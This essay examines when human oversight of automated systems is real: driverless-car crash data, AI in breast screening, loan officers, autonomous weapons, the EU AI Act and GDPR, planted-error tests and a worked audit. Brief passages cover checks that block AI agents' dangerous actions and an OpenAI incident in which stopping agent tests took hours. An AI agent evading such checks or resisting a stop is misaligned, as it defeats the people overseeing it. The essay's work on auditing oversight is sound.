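Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. Deaths are still too rare to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes among American drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so they would have had only three or four over the same distance.

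Some of the difference arises because driverless cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. In the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. They can't explain why Waymo's cars had fewer crashes.

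The age of the other cars does not seem to explain much of the difference either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the newest cars with modern safety features.

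This is strong evidence that the cars drive more safely than people do where they operate. It is weaker evidence about removing an overseer, because it compares the cars with people driving ordinary cars, not with people supervising automated ones. Elish describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a supervised Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking down until just before the crash. One crash can't show that supervised cars are more dangerous than unsupervised ones, but it fits the experiments in which people missed the failures of systems they were monitoring.

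Waymo hasn't removed people completely either. Its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They advise the cars but don't steer them, and only a team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). One person couldn't watch 43 cars but can respond when one signals for help. Staff then don't have to stare at a screen on which nothing happens, provided that the car detects when it is in trouble. The crash figures therefore describe cars with remote help, and outsiders know little about how much that help contributes. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about their remote staff in 2026, calls the role "important and little-understood".

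Unfamiliar conditions are a serious objection to removing people, because a good record on ordinary streets is little evidence of how a system will handle a flood. According to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when floods "stumped" its cars. A taxi company can reasonably suspend service, but Flight 447 shows why handing the problem to a person at the last moment may not be a reasonable answer. A system without an overseer should operate only in conditions its makers have tested, and it needs a safe way to stop when it leaves them. A car can usually pull over, though a stopped car may block an ambulance.

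### One radiologist instead of two

A more cautious approach is to remove only some of the people. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays, and AI could replace one of them. The ScreenTrustCAD study, which Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, tested this with 55,581 women in Stockholm by having two radiologists and an AI system read the same images. One radiologist and the AI together detected 261 cancers, while the two radiologists detected 250.

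The difference is small, but it suggests that the replacement would not miss more cancers. The AI couldn't call a woman back for more tests by itself, because radiologists discussed every suspicious case first. The comparison also missed cancers that no reader had flagged. MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, is stronger in this respect because it followed them between screenings. In that trial, AI selected whether one or two radiologists read each image and marked suspicious areas for them. Reading work fell by 44 per cent, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common.

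The value of a second reader depends on whether she makes different mistakes from the first. If two readers each miss 20 per cent of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if they always miss the same cancers. An AI that is no better than a radiologist can therefore be a good replacement for one of the two, as long as it misses different cancers. The remaining radiologist should record her own view before she sees the AI's, which may otherwise influence hers.

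A fault in an AI system can also recur everywhere the system is used. If one radiologist tends to overlook a certain kind of tumour, her partner will often see it, but if the AI overlooks it, every hospital that uses the AI loses one of its two chances to find it. Similarly, if the bank's model treated parental leave as lost income, every branch would refuse the same applicants. The model might make fewer mistakes on average than the officers did, but its mistakes would repeatedly fall on the same group.

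One correction to the AI also reaches every hospital that uses it. Whether this makes up for repeating the same error across hospitals depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how soon somebody notices. Knight Capital's server sent about 1,500 orders a second, which left no time to study a sample. A hospital could introduce the AI for one patient in ten and compare the results before using it for more.

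### The person who gets the decision

Ji objects that debates about oversight focus on the person using the system and neglect the person it affects. Even when a judge or doctor uses AI sensibly, Ji argues, the defendant or patient still needs a chance to understand the decision, question it and change its terms. A refused applicant might likewise want someone to listen to a reason that the form had no box for.

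A bank whose officers spend ninety seconds on each applicant's file might do better by applicants if it automated the first decision and offered everyone it refused a meeting with an officer who could reverse it. Suppose the model refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants and one in ten of them asks for a meeting. At half an hour each, the meetings would take 100 hours, compared with 250 for reviewing every file. The officer would also learn things that aren't in the file, which would give her a much better chance of being right when the model is wrong.

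However, appeals help only the people who make them. Ji argues that disadvantaged people are least able to bear the consequences when an AI system misdirects them, and they may also be the least likely to complain. The bank would have to look for errors in the refusals that nobody appealed.

Some people would want a human to decide even if she made more mistakes than the system. Higher accuracy wouldn't meet their objection, because it is about how others should treat them. The objection seems stronger for a prison sentence than for a credit card limit, and the law limits full automation in some cases. But these people want someone to actually judge their case, so having a person sign a decision she never considered doesn't give them what they want.

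### Weapons that choose their targets

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop to attacks on targets that a machine has identified. Suppose the machine wrongly identifies 100 people as targets and the operator is too tired or too slow to respond to 30 of them. The weapon attacks those 30 if she is on the loop, but not if she is in it. With no operator, it attacks all 100.

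There is a reasonable case for removing people when a ship has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, since no person could respond in time and the target isn't a human being. Supporters can also argue that a machine might identify targets more accurately than a frightened soldier. And requiring a person's authorisation doesn't guarantee that the person will exercise judgement. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that growing reliance on AI can erode the deliberation that meaningful control of military decisions depends on.

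But when the targets are people, the answers to the earlier objections mostly fail. Neither an appeal nor an audit can undo a death. The enemy tries to create conditions that the designers didn't test. Often nobody learns afterwards whether a victim was a combatant, so an army can't measure the machine's error rate as IIHS measured Waymo's. The moral objection that a person should take responsibility for the decision to kill would remain even if the machine were accurate. An operator who approves targets without thinking doesn't meet that objection. The remedy is to give her the time and information to judge each target, or not to attack.

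### Moving people to where they can do more

When nobody reviews individual outputs, people can still set limits before the system starts. Anthropic's check is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command himself. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which makes software for driverless cars, ban the most dangerous deletion commands altogether. A manager at Garner Health stopped the check from approving messages to other people. They made these decisions once and had time to think about them, unlike a user responding to his fiftieth prompt.

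People can also approve plans. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of single requests, which suggests that the stage at which people review the work matters. A user knows what he wants his program to do and can tell when a plan would do something else, but he may not know whether a particular command is safe. However, the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch. To find that out, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous plans as it planted dangerous commands. Something also has to compare the agent's later actions with the plan.

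Auditing a sample lets people spend longer on each case. With the 250 hours she now spends on 10,000 files, the loan officer could give 750 randomly chosen files twenty minutes each. If the model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the sample will contain seven or eight errors, and she might find six. That is fewer than the 20 she caught by rushing through everything, but she would have time to work out why the ones she found happened. If four of the six involved parental leave, correcting that fault could prevent most of the model's errors in future. If the six had nothing in common, the bank would learn from the audit roughly how often the model fails but not how to fix it.

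A random sample is also bad at finding rare problems. If a fault affects one file in 10,000, a sample of 750 has about a 7 per cent chance of including an affected file. The bank should therefore add files that are more likely to be wrong, such as those of unusual applicants and people who complained.

Auditors need records that the audited company hasn't shaped. Jang had a language model read the crash descriptions that companies file with the US road safety regulator. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the company's description in only seven. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed the events. Missing data also limited the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, because only Waymo had published enough mileage for a comparison. *Rise of the machines* calls its own method of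 coding crash descriptions unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS concluded that the federal monitoring system is inadequate for a large expansion, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). People need a service's crash rate to decide sensibly whether to expand it.

### Conditions for removal

Removing the human overseer is defensible when someone has shown that the system does less harm without one under the conditions in which it will operate. The system must also stay within those conditions and fail safely if it leaves them. Someone outside the operation must be able to find its errors before too many accumulate, and have the power to change or withdraw it. The people it harms must be able to get a decision reversed or, where that is impossible, receive compensation. Routine commands in a programmer's test environment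 can meet these requirements fairly easily, because most mistakes there are reversible. Waymo's cars come close in the cities where they have driven millions of miles, although public monitoring is weak.

People should not be removed where a single error would be catastrophic and permanent and a person has a real chance of preventing it. Poor performance by the current overseers isn't enough to justify removing them either. If a bank gives a loan officer ninety seconds per application, hides the payslips and pays her by the file, her low catch rate is mostly due to how the bank designed the job. The bank should test how she does with enough time and information before concluding that she can't help. If it is unwilling to pay for that, applicants are better off if she doesn't sign off on the decisions at all.

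The bank could automate some loan decisions and keep people involved in others. It could let the model approve small loans by itself, since the bank bears much of the loss if a borrower doesn't repay. For refusals, it could keep an officer who has the file, the time and the authority to approve the loan.

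## How can real oversight be told from its appearance?

The most direct way to tell whether oversight is real is to deliberately give the overseer wrong outputs and count how many she catches. European law requires a suitable person with suitable tools, but it doesn't clearly require this test. A bank can document that it has the person and the tools without learning whether its loan officer ever catches a mistake.

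### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including those that score people's credit. The company that supplies such a system, called the provider, must deliver it in a form that lets overseers do five things, all listed on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

There are two ways to check for such abilities, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor can tick items on a checklist, or run an experiment to see whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. In the loan office, the two might look like this:

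| Ability required by Article 14 | Enough for a checklist | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | A training certificate | The officer knows which applicants the model tends to get wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A signed notice | She still catches wrong recommendations after months in the job |
| Interpret the output correctly | A manual | She can say what a given score implies about the risk of default |
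| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override button | Her overrides take effect, and most of them are right |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | A stop button | In a drill, she stops the model and no applicant suffers for it |

A checklist takes few resources, but a bank can complete it even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments need skilled people to run them, and the results may not apply in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

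The wording of Article 14 leaves room for oversight in name only. Providers must give overseers the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no minimum catch rate. The abilities don't include having enough time for each file or any reason to care about the result, although effective oversight depends on both. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, add that placing the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on the provider neglects design and context as causes of the bias. At the bank, for example, the employer sets the officer's targets and workload. Awareness may not help her much anyway, as Skitka's flying experiment suggested.

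These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus also softened a duty on training, so organisations must support staff in developing their understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

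### The reward for adding a token human

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives organisations a reason to add a person who does nothing. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly, as a loan refusal does. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the bank must normally let the applicant ask for human intervention, give his side and contest the decision. He is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

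If the loan officer presses Confirm on each refusal, the bank can argue that its decisions aren't "solely" automated and that it owes applicants none of this. A bank that admits its model makes the decisions takes on more duties than one that conceals this by having an officer confirm them. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines revised in 2018, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an applicant can't see how his file was reviewed, so he would struggle to prove that nobody considered it.

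In December 2023, the EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA assessed her poorly. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

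The loan officer's bank also buys its scores from an outside company, so her signature might no longer keep that company outside Article 22. That depends largely on how often she departs from the score. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Lenders that want to stay outside the ruling therefore have a reason to produce some overrides, whether or not they are good decisions. The rules may also change. EU governments agreed a position on amending the GDPR in October 2026 but must still negotiate with the European Parliament, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

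### Who should have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. It argues that the policies are worse than useless because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can introduce a questionable system, defend it by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

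Green would place the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would have to show, before using an algorithm, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. At present, critics usually have to show that oversight has failed, often without access to the records they need.

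This would be an improvement, but waiting for evidence can do harm. If the existing human decisions are worse than the algorithm's, as most of the bail judges' overrides were, people suffer from those decisions while the agency prepares its case. An agency should therefore have to compare the new arrangement with the old one, including the old one's mistakes.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to advertising and academic writing. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, so a person in that loop has a definite place and task. A loan decision has no such return path, so Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has on decisions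 and what evidence supports the claim. Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often organisations mislead people this way.

The temptation would exist even without a legal loophole. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews research in which people were more willing to accept AI in areas such as medicine when a human took part. People may assume that a doctor can explain the system's diagnosis or change it, even if she can do neither. The article calls the AI Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve", because the Act relies on overseers to reduce risk and the evidence that they do so is weak. It also says the Act neglects other benefits of involving a person, such as giving patients someone to raise objections with.

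### Professionals and a discriminatory recommendation

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, which is one of the main hopes behind these laws. Its experiment, published in 2025, had 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants received recommendations that discriminated by gender, and others received fair ones.

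The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

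Expertise in lending or hiring evidently wasn't enough. One likely reason is that discrimination is very hard to see in a single case. A refusal may look reasonable for each of 50 women, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares them with 50 similar men. A loan officer told to "watch for bias" can't do so if her screen shows her one file at a time. An auditor could test for bias by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. But Langer and colleagues point out that a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the bank must first decide which one it is testing.

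### Planting errors

Airports have tested their security screeners with planted errors for decades. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. Whether the screener reports the image or misses it, the software then displays a message that it was a test. The airport learns her catch rate for these images during ordinary shifts, and she gets feedback that she would almost never get from real bombs.

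A bank can test whether a loan officer catches errors by putting altered copies of old files in her queue. One might show a monthly income of 400 euros when the payslip says 4,000, with a recommendation to refuse. Since no live application is involved, nobody loses a loan if she misses the error. A test on live files would need a safeguard that intercepts the decision before it takes effect. The bank should also mix in files that experts have checked and found correct, because planted errors can't show how often she overrides correct recommendations.

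A test in the officer's first week would miss any later decline in their ability to catch the system's errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that in his experiments people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether staff can detect failures after repeated exposure to a system.

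Planting errors also makes them more common, which can improve detection because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. If one real score in a hundred is wrong and the bank plants enough errors to raise the share to one in ten, the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate on a day without plants. The bank could keep planting permanently, as airports do, so that staff always work under the conditions in which they were tested.

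Planted errors test only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. They may also cover just one part of the job. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got banned items past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although those airports had been using projected images for years. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including passenger searches, not only whether someone recognised a weapon on a screen.

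A manager who wants a good result can plant obvious errors or warn staff about the test. Reviewers can also learn to recognise the planted cases, for example if the invented applicants all opened their accounts on the same day. An outsider should therefore choose the errors and vary them. Small tests are also easy to misread. If an officer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent.

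### Separating skill from readiness to object

Signal detection theory combines the catch rate and the false override rate into one measure of skill. It assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that she overrides it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct outputs, the distance between the centres of the two curves is

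d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 16 per cent about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer overrides correct outputs as often as wrong ones. Take two invented reviewers:

| | Catch rate | False override rate | z(catch rate) | z(false override rate) | d′ |
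|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 5% | 0.84 | −1.64 | about 2.5 |
| Reviewer B | 15% | 10% | −1.04 | −1.28 | about 0.25 |

Reviewer A can tell wrong outputs from correct ones quite well, while Reviewer B can hardly tell them apart. But a log of overrides would make B look like the more independent reviewer, because in 10,000 files with 100 errors, B would override about 1,005 recommendations and A about 575.

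A high d′ doesn't mean that the reviewer improves decisions. In those 10,000 files, A would correct 80 errors and overturn 495 correct decisions. At that threshold, she helps only if a missed error does at least six times as much harm as a false override. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, she would do best, with the same d′, to raise her threshold until she caught about 27 errors and overturned about 10 correct decisions. So an auditor who has measured her ability with d′ still needs the system's error rate and the rates at which she overrides wrong and correct decisions to judge her effect.

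The calculation depends on the assumed bell curves, which may fit badly for very rare overrides. It also fails if a reviewer makes no false overrides in the test, because z has no finite value at zero. Testers usually add half a case to each count to avoid this. d′ also depends on the choice of test files, since glaring errors mixed with spotless correct files would make any reviewer look skilled.

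### Clues in the ordinary records

Review time per case can show that oversight is impossible. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline marks or on answers that the AI was likely to misjudge.

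The average time can therefore mislead. A sensible reviewer may pass 70 simple answers in a few seconds each and spend a minute on each of the other 12. Comparing the time she spends on difficult and easy cases is more informative. If she spends the same time on the file of a self-employed applicant with three bank accounts as on that of a salaried one, she probably isn't reading either properly. Longer times don't prove that she is reading, since she can easily fake them by leaving a file open while she answers e-mails.

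The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A rate of zero could mean that the model is excellent, the officer is inattentive or the override button doesn't work. The bank learns more if experts assess a sample of the officer's overrides without knowing what she or the model decided. This estimates the share that were right, but not how many of the model's errors she missed. A cautious officer could get a perfect result by overriding only one obvious mistake a year. If managers set a target for the number of overrides, staff can meet it by reversing borderline cases that nobody will question.

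Recording the officer's own decision before she sees the model's shows why she misses errors. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 50 applicants in a test. If she first writes "approve" for 40 of them but changes 30 to "refuse" when she sees the score, she can do the job but is deferring to the model. If she writes "refuse" for 40 from the start, she needs better information or training. In either case she could end up catching 10 of the 50 errors. Deciding first also changes how she works, so the results don't describe how she performs when she sees the score straight away. She can also defeat the measure by always entering the answer she expects from the model, to avoid having to resolve disagreements.

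Written reasons can add evidence to these records. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that people making high-stakes decisions justify them in their own words. A note such as "Payslip shows 4,000, model used 400" is evidence that the officer compared the two figures, but she can paste the same sentence into every file or have a language model write it. The bank should also ask for reasons when she agrees with the model, at least in a random sample of cases, because asking only about overrides would discourage her from overriding the model.

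### Drills for stopping the system

A stop drill tests whether people can halt the system and whether the organisation can work without it. The bank might simulate a fault that makes the model refuse twice as many applicants as usual, then time how long staff take to notice the fault, reach someone with the authority to suspend the model, and suspend it. At OpenAI in July 2026, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first action to stop the tests. A drill could have revealed a delay like that without any agents being out of control.

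Drills are a poor guide to whether staff will order a stop that costs money, because nobody loses business in a simulation and employees who know the drill is simulated have nothing to fear from overreacting. The organisation should also sometimes simulate a harmless surge in refusals, since staff who stop the model at every irregularity will soon lose the authority to stop it. The easiest way to cheat is to announce the drill and hold it on a quiet day with the best people on duty.

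### An audit of one loan-review desk

Suppose auditors examine the work of the loan officer and her colleagues, who review 10,000 recommendations in a quarter and spend ninety seconds on each. The auditors can't tell from repayment which refusals were wrong, so they count a recommendation as wrong if it conflicts with the bank's lending rules after any factual errors in the file are corrected. All the figures are invented, and the starting error and override rates match those in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions.

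The desk would pass a checklist. Every officer has a training certificate and has signed a notice about automation bias, and the screen has an override button and a stop button.

The logs are less reassuring, because ninety seconds is too short for a proper review. In a timed trial, an experienced underwriter needs about five minutes to read an average file. The officers overrode 119 recommendations during the quarter. Two senior underwriters reassess those files without seeing the earlier decisions and find that 20 of the overrides were right and 99 were wrong. A random sample of all the files suggests that the model is wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

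Over the next quarter, the auditors add 100 planted errors and 400 files they have verified as correct. The staff know tests take place but not when. The officers catch 20 of the errors and override 4 of the correct recommendations, which gives a d′ of about 1.5.

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped income, with the right figure on a payslip | 40 | 14 |
| Another customer's debts in the file | 30 | 6 |
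| Parental leave counted as lost income | 30 | 0 |

The officers do better than chance, but they miss most errors. They caught none of the 30 parental-leave errors, which suggests that nobody told them about this fault and that more time wouldn't have helped. The bank should have its supplier correct the model, and warn the officers about the fault in the meantime.

In the stop drill, the officers take 40 minutes to notice that refusals have doubled, and two more hours to reach the only manager who can suspend the model. This is slow, but the letters don't leave until the next morning, so the manager can still hold them. The stop button works, but the auditors find that the bank's software treats a missing score as a refusal, so pressing the button would have refused everyone.

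The auditors then change the working conditions and test the officers on a new set of planted and verified files. The officers now get five minutes per file, see the payslips, are told about the parental-leave fault and record their own decision before seeing the recommendation. They catch 65 per cent of the errors and override 2 per cent of the correct recommendations. Their d′ rises to about 2.4, so they have become better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, not just more willing to override. Because the auditors made all the changes at once, they can't tell which one helped most.

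But if the officers reviewed every file this way, they would still make the bank's decisions worse, because each quarter they would correct 65 errors and turn 198 correct decisions into wrong ones. A better plan is to send them only the files whose recommendations are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a simple program picks out 300 files in which the payslip and the recorded income disagree, the debts may belong to someone else, or the applicant has been on parental leave. Suppose also that 60 of these files have wrong recommendations.

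| Per quarter | No review | Current desk | New job, all files | New job, 300 selected files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 20 | 65 | 39 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0 | 99 | 198 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 100 | 179 | 233 | 66 |
| Hours of review | 0 | 250 | 833 | 25 |

The figures in the last column hold only if the officers do as well on the selected files as they did in the test, which the auditors would have to check. Forty errors would also remain in files that no officer sees. The bank could use some of the 225 hours it saves to audit a random sample of those files, and some to meet with refused applicants.

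The bank would also have to acknowledge that most of its refusals were solely automated, since no officer would consider them. It would need a lawful ground for these refusals under Article 22 of the GDPR, and would have to tell applicants that they can ask for a person to intervene. Under the old arrangement, the bank could have claimed that a member of staff had reviewed every file, but applicants would have received 113 more wrong decisions each quarter.
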